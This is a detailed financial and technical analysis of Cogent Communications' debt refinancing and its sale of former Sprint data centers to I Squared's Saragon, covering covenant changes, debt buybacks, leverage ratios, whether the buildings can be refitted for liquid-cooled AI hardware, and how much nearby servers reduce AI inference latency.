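Lenders usually judge a company's debt against its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). Net leverage is debt minus cash, divided by a year's EBITDA. A company with $700 million in debt, $100 million in cash and $100 million in annual EBITDA has net leverage of 6.

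Cogent's net leverage was 6.79 at the end of March 2026, above its target of 4. In November 2025 it had cut its quarterly dividend by 98%, to 2 cents a share, and stopped buying back shares until it reaches that target, according to the *Cogent (CCOI) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

### What Cogent owed

Holders of secured notes have a claim on particular assets. If the borrower defaults, they collect from those assets before other lenders do. Holders of unsecured notes have no such claim, and they normally charge more interest for the extra risk.

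Before the sale, Cogent had $600 million of secured notes at 6.5% interest, due in 2032, and $750 million of unsecured notes at 7%, due on June 15, 2027. It had issued $450 million of the unsecured notes in 2022, before the Sprint purchase, and the other $300 million in 2024. It also owed $630 million on long-term fiber leases that count as debt under accounting rules.

The rest seems to be mainly notes backed by IPv4 addresses, the numerical addresses that computers use on the internet. Cogent owns 37.8 million of these addresses and rents out about 15 million. The credit rating agency KBRA (2026) affirmed its ratings on the notes in April after judging their built-in protections sufficient.

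The notes due in 2027 were the urgent problem. Cogent didn't have $750 million to spare, so it would have to borrow most of the money again.

### Permission to borrow more

Cogent planned to replace the unsecured notes with secured ones, but its contract with the holders of the 2032 notes limited the secured debt it could take on to 4 times its yearly cash flow, as defined in the contract. Such limits protect existing holders, who would have to share their collateral with new secured lenders.

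In March 2026 Cogent planned to get under the limit by selling about $569 million of fiber leases to another of its own units and renting the fiber back for ten years, according to Yahoo! Finance's *Cogent Communications Details $750M Secured Refi Plan, Data Center Sale Talks*. The new rental would be an operating lease, which the leverage calculation apparently left out. Secured leverage would be 3.91 after the refinancing, although Cogent would still use and pay for the same fiber.

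At that stage, management said it didn't need the data center sale to refinance and expected to complete the refinancing first, according to Quartr's *Cogent Communications (CCOI) J.P. Morgan 2026 Global Leveraged Finance Conference summary* (2026).

On June 15, two weeks before the sale closed, the holders of the 2032 notes agreed to raise the limit from 4.00 to 4.75. In return, Cogent Communications promised to use data center proceeds to retire debt at a discount, with at least half going to the 2032 notes. It also promised not to move fiber leases out of the group of companies that backs the notes, with limited exceptions, and not to count the proceeds toward what it could pay shareholders.

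The new limit was just high enough. Under the 2032 notes' definitions, Cogent's total leverage was 4.56 at the end of June and its secured leverage was 2.81. The 2027 notes appear to account for the whole difference, so replacing all of them with secured notes would have raised secured leverage to 4.56. That was too high for the old limit and slightly below the new one. (Both ratios are lower than Cogent's headline figure because they leave out some of its debts and use a more generous measure of cash flow.)

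The noteholders had good reason to want a commitment on how Cogent would use the proceeds, because it had put the former Sprint buildings in subsidiaries that were not liable for the notes. The holders therefore had no direct claim on the buildings or on the money from selling them. Schaeffer said on Cogent's August call that the structure was meant to shield lenders from the buildings' running costs. Until the June agreement, it also left Cogent free to spend the proceeds on something else.

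### Buying debt at 90 cents on the dollar

The 2032 notes were trading below face value, the amount Cogent must repay when they fall due. They pay 6.5% interest, but by August investors wanted a return of almost 9% to hold them, so the price had fallen to about 90 cents on the dollar. Cogent could therefore cancel $100 of debt by spending about $90.

| Month | Face value | Average price per $100 | Cost | Gain |
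|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| June | $20.4 million | $91.955 | $18.8 million | $1.6 million |
| July | $118.4 million | $90.071 | $106.6 million | $11.8 million |
| Total | $138.8 million | $90.348 | $125.4 million | $13.4 million |

The costs in the table are face value multiplied by price. Cogent's finance chief, Thaddeus Weed, gave the total as $126.2 million, which doesn't quite fit the reported gain. The extra $0.8 million may be interest accumulated since the last payment date.

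The purchases reduced the 2032 notes to $461.2 million and will save Cogent about $9 million a year in interest. They did not reduce the debt due in less than a year, but Cogent had needed the 2032 holders' permission to refinance that debt as planned.

Schaeffer said Cogent had committed at least $175 million of the proceeds to buying back debt at a discount. Weed said $168 million, about three-quarters of the net proceeds, had been set aside for this at closing. Schaeffer believed Cogent had already met its obligation to the 2032 holders. That seems right, since $125.4 million is more than half of the $224.2 million Cogent received after costs.

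About $99 million was left. Ana Goshko of Bank of America asked whether Cogent would put it toward the 2027 notes, and Schaeffer said his main aim over the next couple of weeks was to reduce the amount that needed refinancing. Walen (2026) reports in *Cogent Communications (NASDAQ:CCOI) Announces Earnings Results* that the 2027 notes were down to $700 million by November.

Cogent's gross debt (debt before subtracting cash) fell by $197 million in the third quarter. Adding the June purchases brings the total to $217 million, close to the net proceeds of the sale. Some of the reduction probably came from routine lease payments, but Cogent seems to have used most of the money to reduce debt.

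### How much the sale lowered leverage

Cogent's net leverage fell from 6.79 at the end of March to 6.23 at the end of June because it received I Squared's cash. The debt buybacks barely affected the ratio, because paying off debt with cash reduces both by nearly the same amount.

The sale should have lowered Cogent's leverage ratio further. Cogent's adjusted EBITDA was about $292 million in the year to June, based on quarterly figures from the company and from AllInvestView's *Cogent Communications Holdings, Inc. Earnings Recaps* (2026). The $224.2 million of net proceeds was 0.77 times that amount, but the ratio fell by only 0.56.

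| | End of March | End of June | End of June without the sale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Net debt, Cogent's measure | $2.00 billion | $1.82 billion | $2.04 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA, previous 12 months | $294 million | $292 million | $292 million |
| Net leverage | 6.79 | 6.23 | 7.0 |

The net debt figures in the table are the reported ratios multiplied by EBITDA. They imply that, excluding the sale, Cogent's net debt grew by about $44 million in three months. All of the improvement in leverage came from the sale, which also hid a deterioration in the rest of the business.

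Cogent's measure is also generous because T-Mobile's payments to Cogent for taking over the loss-making Sprint business improve the ratio twice. The payments make up about $100 million of yearly EBITDA, and Cogent also reduces its debt figure by the $151.5 million that T-Mobile still owes.

Counting the payments once is reasonable, since T-Mobile can be expected to make them. But they will largely end in November 2027, five months after the unsecured notes fall due, and anyone lending to Cogent beyond then has to consider its finances without them. Without the payments in either figure, net debt is $1.97 billion and EBITDA is $192 million, so net leverage is a little over 10.

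### The missed refinancing

In August, Schaeffer expected to complete the refinancing by the end of September. Cogent had waited partly because repaying the 2027 notes before June 15, 2026 would have meant compensating their holders for lost interest.

He already expected the new debt to be more expensive. The secured notes were yielding 8.8% or 8.9%. At 8.85%, Cogent would pay about $62 million a year on $700 million of debt, up from the $49 million it was paying at 7%. The $13 million increase would exceed the interest saved by buying back the 2032 notes.

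September ended without a deal. In mid-October S&P Global Ratings lowered Cogent's credit rating from B- to CCC+ because the company hadn't refinanced the unsecured notes in the expected time, according to *Cogent通訊延遲債務再融資釀危機 標普降評股價應聲下跌一成* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that drew on Bloomberg. S&P considers borrowers rated B- vulnerable but currently able to pay, while it thinks those rated CCC+ depend on favorable conditions to meet their obligations.

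The same article cites a report by the research firm Green Street that Cogent had hired the investment bank Evercore and the law firm Latham & Watkins to help with the 2027 notes. Companies hire such advisers both for ordinary refinancings and for negotiations with lenders who may not be repaid in full, so the appointments alone don't show which Cogent was preparing for. Cogent's shares fell 10% that day.

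Cogent told investors on November 5 that it was considering several proposals with its advisers, but it gave no terms or timetable. It also suspended its dividend of 2 cents a quarter, which saves only about $4 million a year on about 51 million shares. The 98% dividend cut in 2025 had saved around $200 million a year.

Cogent's shares closed at $3.98 the next day, down from a high of $28.70 in the previous twelve months. At that price, all of Cogent's stock was worth $204 million, less than the $225 million I Squared had paid for ten of its data centers. Shareholders own only what is left after a company's debts, and investors evidently doubted that much would be left.

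Cogent reported gross leverage of 6.94 in November, down from about 7.5 at the end of June. Gross leverage doesn't subtract cash from debt, so the 6.94 isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 6.23, which is net of cash.

### Can Cogent carry the debt?

Management argues that the business is becoming more profitable as it shrinks. Revenue fell by 1.8% in the third quarter, but adjusted EBITDA rose by $2.8 million to $73.9 million. Cogent has cut staff and is selling more services over its own network. According to MarketBeat, each additional dollar of revenue from those services adds about 90 cents to profit, compared with about 45 cents for services on lines rented from other companies. Revenue from wavelengths, high-capacity links that each use one color of light in a fiber, was 57% higher than a year earlier.

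Schaeffer said in May that underlying EBITDA had grown by an average of slightly more than $5 million a quarter since the Sprint purchase. At that rate, growth would replace T-Mobile's payments of $25 million a quarter at about the time they stop. But adjusted EBITDA was $73.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 and almost exactly the same a year later. T-Mobile paid the same amount in both quarters, so underlying EBITDA barely grew over the year.

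Goshko's main concern was free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid its running costs, interest and capital spending. She told Schaeffer that Cogent wasn't generating any, and that buyers of new debt would want to see some. He answered that Cogent was "okay on cash flow" with T-Mobile's payments but that it was "challenging" without them.

Cogent appears to have been short of cash in the second quarter, even with the payments. Adjusted EBITDA was $71.1 million. After $38.5 million in capital spending and $9.7 million in lease repayments, $22.9 million was left. Interest on the 2027 and 2032 notes is almost exactly that much each quarter, and Cogent also had to pay interest on its leases and on the notes backed by internet addresses.

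Schaeffer expects capital spending to keep falling. It was 31% lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, despite rising equipment prices. He also acknowledged that Cogent couldn't "asset sell our way to perpetual cash flow growth".

Walter Piecyk, an analyst at LightShed, asked why Cogent didn't sell its internet addresses, since rental income from them had grown only 0.5% in the quarter. Schaeffer replied that it had grown 18.1% over the year and that selling in the current market wouldn't get the best value. Some of the addresses already serve as collateral, so a sale would also raise less for Cogent's other lenders than you would expect from the number of addresses.

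### The 14 sites still for sale

Cogent's next asset sale is more likely to come from the 14 large Sprint sites it still owns. These have 56 megawatts of inbound power in total, and individual sites range from 14 megawatts in Fort Worth to just under one in Pearl City, Hawaii.

By November Cogent had non-binding letters of intent to sell four of them for about $100 million in total, with closing planned for early 2027. If these are the four sites for which it was rejecting bids in August, the bidders have presumably raised their offers.

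Whether $100 million is a good price depends largely on whether Fort Worth is one of the four sites. The other 13 sites average 3.2 megawatts. Fort Worth and three average sites would have about 24 megawatts, making the price $4.2 million per megawatt, the same as I Squared paid. Four average sites without Fort Worth would have 13 megawatts, making the price nearly $8 million per megawatt.

The $100 million isn't certain, since Cogent's earlier $144 million sale fell through after a similar letter. Even if all 14 sites sold at I Squared's price per megawatt, the $238 million would cover only about a third of the 2027 notes. Those proceeds would have lowered June's net leverage from 6.23 to about 5.4. To reach a ratio of 4 with the same EBITDA, Cogent would have had to cut its net debt by about $650 million.

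In August, Schaeffer hadn't promised lenders the proceeds from the remaining sites, but he said he would consider it if buyers of the new notes wanted him to.

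## Whether the buildings can hold AI hardware

I Squared bought the ten buildings for AI inference, but Cogent had fitted them out mainly for ordinary servers. The newest AI hardware uses far more power per cabinet and needs liquid cooling. A building can have enough electricity for this hardware but lack the pipes and cables it needs, or floors strong enough to hold it.

### How an AI cabinet differs from an ordinary one

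An ordinary server cabinet draws several kilowatts. AI cabinets can draw 20 to 30 times as much, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. The current high-end system from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs (the processors that run most AI models) in a single cabinet. The server maker Supermicro's guide to housing this system, *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, allows 227 kilowatts for each cabinet.

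Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so one Vera Rubin cabinet gives off as much as 150 household electric heaters. It takes up less than eight square feet of floor, based on the dimensions in GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, and weighs about 4,000 pounds, according to Hashrate Index.

Earlier 72-GPU cabinets needed much less power. NVIDIA (2025) lists its GB200 at about 120 kilowatts, and TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* lists its weight as 3,000 pounds. Lenovo lists its version of the next model, the GB300, at 136 kilowatts.

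NVIDIA also makes a smaller machine, the DGX B300, an eight-GPU server that uses 14.5 kilowatts. The B300 edition of NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts four in a standard cabinet.

| System | GPUs per cabinet | Power per cabinet | Weight | Cooling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Four DGX B300 servers | 32 | about 56 kW | 1,480 lb plus the cabinet | Air |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | about 120 kW | 3,000 lb | Mostly liquid |
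| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 136 kW | not given | Mostly liquid |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 227 kW | about 4,000 lb | All liquid |

### Air, rear doors and cold plates

Most servers have fans that pull cool air in at the front and blow hot air out at the back. The fans in a DGX B300 server move 1,500 cubic feet of air a minute at 70% speed, according to NVIDIA, and the air must enter at no more than 86°F. At full power, the air leaves about 30 degrees hotter. Cooling a Vera Rubin cabinet with the same airflow per kilowatt would take about 23,500 cubic feet a minute, equivalent to an 18-mile-an-hour wind through the entire front of the cabinet.

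A rear-door heat exchanger replaces the back door of a cabinet with a radiator full of cold water. The servers stay as they are, and their fans push hot air through the radiator before it reaches the room. M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (2025), a supplier's presentation, gives a limit of 60 kilowatts for a cabinet of four B300 servers with such a door. The door needs the same water connections as a GB300 cabinet, so the building still needs pipes.

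Direct liquid cooling pumps coolant through cold plates, which are metal plates with internal channels that sit on the processors. Liquid works much better than air because water can absorb about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the coolant enters at up to 113°F (45°C) and leaves at about 131°F. At those temperatures, roughly 90 gallons a minute would cool a Vera Rubin cabinet.

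The GB200 and GB300 use cold plates for the main processors and fans for much of the rest, while Vera Rubin has no fans. Lenovo's GB300 releases 118 kilowatts of heat into the liquid and 18 into the air. Those 18 kilowatts are more than an ordinary cabinet produces, so a room that houses the GB300 needs good air conditioning as well as liquid cooling.

The maximum density that air can cool depends on the building. Salivio (2026), in *Edged US opens waterless AI data centre in Mesa, Arizona*, reports that a new data center near Phoenix can cool more than 120 kilowatts per cabinet with air and more than 400 with liquid. Its designers could plan the whole building around that airflow. In a converted telephone building, air cooling will probably reach its limit at a much lower density, and the 60 kilowatts of a rear-door cabinet is a more realistic maximum without cold plates.

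### What an average site could hold

The ten sites have about 37 megawatts of critical IT load, or 3.7 megawatts each on average. If an average site held nothing else, it could power 16 Vera Rubin cabinets:

3,700 kW ÷ 227 kW = 16.3 cabinets, and 16 × 72 = 1,152 GPUs.

Existing customers will have some of the power, though how much is unknown. If they had half, 1,850 kilowatts would be left, enough for eight cabinets and 576 GPUs.

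The calculation slightly overestimates what a site can hold because it leaves almost no power for storage and network switches. Supermicro offers a package of 1,152 GPUs and allows 5 megawatts for it. An average site has 5.3 megawatts of inbound power, which is just enough for one package if the 5 megawatts includes cooling. If it doesn't, the site could hold only 11 cabinets.

NVIDIA's specification for its Vera Rubin system gives a more optimistic estimate of 40,000 GPUs in a 100-megawatt facility. At that rate, an average Saragon site would hold about 2,100. But the estimate is for a large new facility with software that continually moves power to the cabinets that need it.

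Liquid cooling could also increase the critical load. Cogent's buildings have a PUE of about 1.43, so cooling and electrical losses take 1.6 of an average site's 5.3 megawatts. At an illustrative PUE of 1.2, the same connection could supply 4.4 megawatts to computers, enough for 19 cabinets. I Squared would also need batteries and distribution equipment that could handle the higher load.

Individual sites also differ from the average. If Phoenix has only about two megawatts of inbound power, as its low price suggests, it could hold six Vera Rubin cabinets.

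### What it could serve

In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave published the first measurements of AI inference on Vera Rubin, using DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin produced 96,446 tokens a second per megawatt when each user received 300 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

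That megawatt includes the power for cooling, so it can be compared with a site's inbound power. At 5.3 megawatts, an average site could produce about 511,000 tokens a second and serve 1,700 users at once, or 850 with half the power.

Those numbers assume 300 tokens a second, or about 225 words, which is far faster than anyone can read. Ibarra and colleagues put the fast modes of current leading models at around 100 tokens a second. At slower speeds, a GPU can process more requests at once, so the same site could serve many more people. High speeds matter most for software agents and for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

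The test used answers of about 1,000 tokens. At that length, the site could produce 44 million answers a day if it ran at full capacity around the clock. All ten sites could produce about 440 million, or seven for each of the 63 million people that I Squared Capital counts in its nine markets. Actual output would be lower, since people ask fewer questions at night and Cogent's buildings probably use more power for cooling than the benchmark assumes. NVIDIA also estimates that an agent can use up to 15 times as many tokens as a traditional AI application.

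DeepSeek R1 is no longer widely used, and models with several times as many parameters would generally produce fewer tokens per megawatt. CoreWeave's machine was also a pre-production sample running early software, so output from the same model should improve.

At speeds of up to 100 tokens a second per user, Vera Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300. A tenant using Vera Rubin could therefore match the output of a site full of GB300s with about half the power, provided the building could cool the newer cabinets.

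The sites are much too small for training large models. Training works best with many GPUs close together, because they constantly exchange results. *Stream Phoenix* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one AI data center in Goodyear, a suburb of Phoenix, has 64 megawatts for its computers, 17 times as much as the average Saragon site. Epoch AI expects it to reach 220 megawatts by early 2030. Companies plan the largest training campuses now under construction in gigawatts. One gigawatt would power 200 of Supermicro's packages, or 230,400 GPUs. The new building in Mesa that Salivio describes has 36 megawatts, about as much as all ten of Saragon's sites together can supply to computers.

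### What a refit needs

Liquid cooling needs two loops of pipe. One circulates coolant through the cabinets, and the other carries the heat out of the building. They meet in a coolant distribution unit, which passes heat from one to the other without mixing the liquids. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a unit that can handle 1,800 kilowatts, enough for about eight cabinets. A full site would need two, plus at least one spare. The building's loop connects to the unit through five-inch pipes, and its water has to meet an industry quality standard.

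The operator needs somewhere outside to release the heat. Because Vera Rubin accepts coolant at 113°F, NVIDIA expects many sites to use dry coolers, which are large radiators with outside air blowing through them. The air has to be cooler than the liquid, which is easy in Chicago but difficult in Phoenix, where summer afternoons often pass 110°F. NVIDIA also cites Phoenix as a hard climate, though it thinks warm places may need chillers on only a few days a year. I Squared would need roof space or land for this equipment at each site.

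The electrical work is just as extensive. Inside the cabinet, a Vera Rubin system runs on direct current at 54 volts. Sprint's telephone equipment used a similar 48 volts, but its old power systems are of little help because carrying 227 kilowatts across a room at 54 volts would mean a current of 4,200 amperes and require an enormous amount of copper. The cabinet therefore takes in alternating current at a higher voltage and converts it internally. A reference design described by Data Centre Magazine (2026) raises the supply to 480 volts. American server rooms commonly use 208 volts, so a refit would probably involve new cables and switchgear.

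Vertiv's *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs* describes a 7-megawatt design, about the size of two average Saragon sites, for GB200 cabinets. It has 48 AI cabinets and another 48 for supporting equipment, with the supporting cabinets at 14 kilowatts each. Even with cold plates, air carries away 28% of the heat. The computers need 12 large battery systems in groups of four, and any three in a group can carry that group's load.

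Vertiv also includes batteries for the cooling system. The air in an ordinary server room takes some minutes to heat up after the cooling stops, but a powerful liquid-cooled chip can overheat within seconds if its coolant stops moving. The batteries keep the pumps running until the generators start. Cogent's existing generators may be large enough, since the total load needn't rise, but I Squared would have to check that the backup system covers the new pumps.

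The GB200 edition of NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* generally calls for a building in which no single failure stops the computers and staff can service any part without a shutdown. Tenants have good reason to insist on this, given what the hardware costs. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Goodyear data center at $2.4 billion, or $37.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, filling an average Saragon site would cost about $139 million, six times what I Squared paid for it.

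The buildings' floors may be an advantage. A Vera Rubin cabinet puts more than 500 pounds on each square foot beneath it, although the aisles around it reduce the average load across the floor. Telephone switches and their batteries were heavy too, and a concrete floor at ground level can usually bear this load. Upper stories and raised floors need an engineer's inspection. Sixteen cabinets cover only about 125 square feet, so I Squared could place them in the strongest part of each building.

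### What the work might cost

The 2026 cost surveys cover new construction, so they give only an indirect estimate for a refit. CBRE puts the most demanding new projects at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt, which is $2.7 million to $4.7 million more than JLL's average for all projects. If that difference is roughly the extra cost of supporting dense hardware, equipping all 37 megawatts would cost $100 million to $174 million.

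The two firms may count different things, and a refit can cost more or less than building new. I Squared already has buildings, generators and grid connections, which should save money. But it would have to remove equipment before replacing it, and it would have to work around customers whose computers can't be switched off.

On this estimate, the purchase and refit together would cost $8.8 million to $10.8 million per megawatt, well below $14 million. Refitting the buildings for dense hardware would eliminate nearly all of I Squared's cost advantage over the cheapest new data centers, but those data centers probably couldn't hold such hardware either.

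The time needed to prepare the buildings for AI hardware would depend mainly on the electrical work. NVIDIA's suppliers can put together a Vera Rubin cabinet in about two hours, according to Hashrate Index. I Squared can avoid much of the long wait for transformers and generators if it stays within the existing power supply. If it wants more power, it will also depend on the local utility, which may have to upgrade a substation first.

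### The liquid-cooling claim

I Squared says Saragon's facilities have "liquid-cooling capabilities". That could mean pipes and coolant distribution units are already installed, or only that there is room for them. For a tenant, the difference could be months of work and millions of dollars.

Elsewhere in the launch notice, I Squared says Saragon "will also support high-density and liquid-cooled deployments". The future tense is consistent with a plan to install the equipment when a customer signs a contract. That would be sensible, because customers' requirements differ and idle cooling equipment earns nothing. But it would also mean that a building with available power may still need new equipment before it can hold AI hardware.

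The launch notice doesn't break down the power by site or give the maximum power per cabinet, the number of cabinets ready for liquid cooling, or the load the floors can bear.

Cogent spent $30 million on the entire conversion of the ten sites, or $0.8 million per megawatt of critical load. At that level of spending, it is very unlikely to have installed liquid cooling at all ten, though one or two rooms may have it. Phoenix Business Journal describes Saragon as "repurposing" its buildings, which suggests that much of the work remains to be done.

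### Hardware that can do without liquid

The DGX B300 would be much easier to install. It runs on ordinary alternating current and fits in a standard cabinet. NVIDIA's reference design puts four in each cabinet, but allows fewer where power or cooling is limited. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, written for an older server, describes this as using more floor space to make up for limited cooling.

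Saragon has spare floor space. An average site could power 255 of these servers, with 2,040 GPUs. With one server per cabinet, each cabinet would have about 100 square feet, including aisles. The heat would be more concentrated than in a room of ordinary servers, but each cabinet would draw about a quarter of the limit for rear-door cooling. With half the power, a site could still run 127 servers, with 1,016 GPUs.

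One server can also hold a very large model. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 1.5 terabytes in a compressed format. A DGX B300 server has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, which leaves about 0.8 terabytes for the conversations in progress.

The drawback is lower output. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running a newer DeepSeek model on eight-GPU B300 servers and the 72-GPU GB300.

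| Speed for each user | B300, cost per million tokens | GB300 NVL72, cost per million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| 70 tokens a second | $0.04 | $0.01 |
| 111 tokens a second | $0.07 | $0.03 |
| 151 tokens a second | $0.12 | $0.18 |

At 70 tokens a second, the B300 costs about four times as much per token as the other system. The two cost almost the same per GPU-hour and use similar amounts of power per GPU, so the B300 must produce far fewer tokens per megawatt at that speed. The B300 is cheaper per token only at the highest speed in the comparison.

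The number of linked GPUs probably explains most of the gap. Large models now usually have a mixture-of-experts design, with many smaller networks, only a few of which are used for each token. With 72 GPUs linked, each can hold fewer of these networks and run them for more users at a time. Reading a network's parameters from memory takes time, so serving more users with each reading reduces the time per user. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* makes the same case for larger groups of GPUs. NVIDIA profits from selling the bigger system, but the SemiAnalysis figures support its argument at ordinary speeds.

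Low rent wouldn't make up for a fourfold difference. At the average asking rent of $195 per kilowatt per month, housing one B300 GPU costs about 48 cents an hour. SemiAnalysis puts the total cost of owning and running it at $2.26 an hour, so free rent would lower the cost by only about a fifth.

Air-cooled servers therefore suit the buildings, but they are less suitable for companies that serve the largest models to millions of people. They make more sense for a business that runs its own smaller model, or one that already owns the servers and needs somewhere to put them. Saragon rents out space and power, so its tenants would choose the hardware and bear most of the cost of lower output.

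Tenants will have fewer air-cooled machines to choose from. NVIDIA says the DGX Rubin NVL8, which succeeds the B300 in its range of eight-GPU servers, comes only with liquid cooling. A tenant that moves in with B300 servers may need cold plates and coolant pipes when it replaces those servers.

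## Whether AI inference needs to be near its users

Given the buildings' size and the work they need, I Squared's case for them depends heavily on their location. Its co-founder Gautam Bhandari argued that the move toward inference will raise demand for dense data centers close to people, with low latency (the delay between sending a request and receiving the reply). Biswas similarly described the purchase for Reuters as part of a shift from large training sites to sites nearer to users.

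Bhandari claimed both that inference is growing and that companies will run it close to their users. The growth is hard to dispute. Together AI, a cloud company that runs openly available models, was serving 400 trillion tokens a month by June 2026, according to the investment firm Vista Equity Partners (2026). All ten Saragon sites running at full capacity could generate about 13 trillion a month, based on the benchmark figures for Vera Rubin. Together's total probably includes the text customers send in, which is much cheaper to process than the text a model writes. But Together is only one company, and others are much larger.

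That growth won't necessarily fill buildings in Stockton or Nashville, because companies could serve all of it from a few enormous sites. Their choice depends partly on how much delay the distance to users would add.

### The delay that distance adds

Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip takes about 1 millisecond to a server 100 kilometers away and 10 milliseconds to one 1,000 kilometers away.

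Real connections are slower because cables don't run in straight lines and routers add small delays. *DeServe* (2025), a paper on running models on scattered GPUs, gives about 60 milliseconds between the east and west coasts of the United States. The paper describes this as a one-way time, but it fits a round trip better, since light needs about 40 milliseconds to cross the country and come back. That suggests real connections take about 50% longer than the theoretical time.

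| | Server 50 km away | Server 1,000 km away |
|---|---:|---:|
| Light in fiber, round trip | 0.5 ms | 10 ms |
| With half as much again for routing | about 1 ms | 15 ms |
| New encrypted connection and first request | about 2 ms | 45 ms |

The last row assumes three round trips. Two computers usually need one to open a connection, one to agree on encryption, and one for the request and its reply. Each later request on the same connection needs only one. A server 1,000 kilometers away, slightly farther than Chicago is from Atlanta, therefore adds 43 milliseconds to the first request and 14 to each later one. The user's own Wi-Fi or mobile connection often adds more than that, wherever the server is.

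Traffic between a user and a server in the same city may still leave that city. In Stockton, for example, it may go to the San Francisco Bay Area and back if the user's internet provider and the data center's network don't connect locally.

Many of Saragon's sites also have large data centers nearby, so their advantage is smaller than it would be at 1,000 kilometers. The Elkridge building is about 65 kilometers from Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. By the same estimate, serving a user in Elkridge from that building instead of Loudoun County would save about 1 millisecond.

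### How long current models take to answer

*Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, defines time to first token as the time between the system accepting a request and producing the first piece of output. Many current models first write out a chain of reasoning that the user may not see, so the user notices the time to the first token of the actual answer.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 2.27 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1 at its lowest effort setting, the fastest of that model's five versions. The equivalent wait for GPT-6 Astra was 2.46 seconds. For Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort, the wait was 127 to 169 seconds, depending on which cloud company ran the model.

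| Model and setting | Wait for the answer to begin | Full reply of 500 tokens | Share added by 43 ms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 2.27 s | at least 9.5 s | under 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 2.46 s | at least 11.7 s | under 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 127–169 s | 134–176 s | 0.03% |

The "at least" figures combine each model's shortest wait with its highest output speed, although no single version achieves both. Moving the server 1,000 kilometers closer would shorten even these times by less than 1%. The 42-second gap between the fastest and slowest providers of Claude Fable 5 is about 1,000 times as long as the time saved.

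Distance also delays only the start of a reply. A server sends tokens one after another without waiting for the user's computer to acknowledge each one, so a long cable doesn't slow the stream. In *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware*, Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) found that small local machines looked more competitive if remote delivery added 30 or 60 milliseconds to every token. But those delays were hypothetical, and the delay per token should be far smaller on an ordinary fiber connection.

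Some advocates of local computing give much higher estimates of the network's share. *Solving AI Foundational Model Latency with Telco Infrastructure* (2025), which argues for placing models at telephone companies' sites, puts it at 20% to 40% of the total, citing a 2022 source. Its own figures support that only for very short answers. It allows 50 to 150 milliseconds per request for the network and, for an older model, at least 200 milliseconds of computing per token. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take at least 20 seconds, and the network would account for less than 1% of that time.

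The benefit is greater for people far from any large data center. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) reports that network delays to popular AI services range from tens to hundreds of milliseconds, depending on the provider and the user's location. The longest delays presumably affect users on other continents, and a data center in Kansas City can't shorten those.

### Queues can matter more than distance

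In *WANSpec* (2026), Martin and Dogar provide some of the best evidence on how distance affects response times in practice. They sent very short prompts from seven of Amazon's cloud regions to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, running in six regions. They measured the time to the first token over three days in August 2025 and repeated the experiment in January 2026, collecting more than 900,000 samples.

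The typical request got the quickest response when the model ran in the sender's region. But for senders in London, Northern Virginia and Oregon, the time within which 95% of requests succeeded was shortest when they used a model on another continent. In the second round, Martin and Dogar also measured how long it took to open a network connection, which stayed steady. They concluded that the slowest requests were likely delayed by queues for busy GPUs.

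These results are somewhat encouraging for I Squared. All three regions are major cloud hubs, and a data center elsewhere with spare GPUs could offer faster service than a crowded hub close to users. But the benefit comes from the spare GPUs, which a tenant could install almost anywhere.

### Which kinds of work gain from a nearby server

Chat is a small part of what companies use AI for, and some other work is much more sensitive to delay.

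| Work | What sets the pace | Gain from a server in the same city |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Several seconds of computing | Barely noticeable |
| Long reasoning | Minutes of computing | None in practice |
| Overnight batch jobs | A deadline hours away | None |
| Agents | Many model and tool calls in a row | Small, unless the data is there too |
| Voice | The pause between speakers | Modest |
| Interactive video | A new picture up to 60 times a second | Noticeable |
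| Robot control | Cycles of 10 ms or less | Large, but an onboard computer is better |
| Content delivery | Many people requesting the same file | Large |

In conversation, people usually leave about 200 milliseconds between one speaker and the next. A voice assistant has to recognize speech, write a reply and turn it into sound, so 14 milliseconds is worth saving, though it is only 7% of a natural pause. A model that takes two seconds to begin answering is too slow for voice wherever it runs. Voice services generally need smaller, faster models, which would also be easier to run in Saragon's buildings.

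Interactive video has the strongest reason to run in a data center near its users. At 60 frames a second, each frame lasts 17 milliseconds, so using a server 1,000 kilometers away delays the response to a viewer's actions by almost a whole extra frame. Analyzing security camera footage in the city where it is recorded can also save a lot of long-distance traffic. A thousand cameras sending 5 megabits a second each would fill half of a 10-gigabit link.

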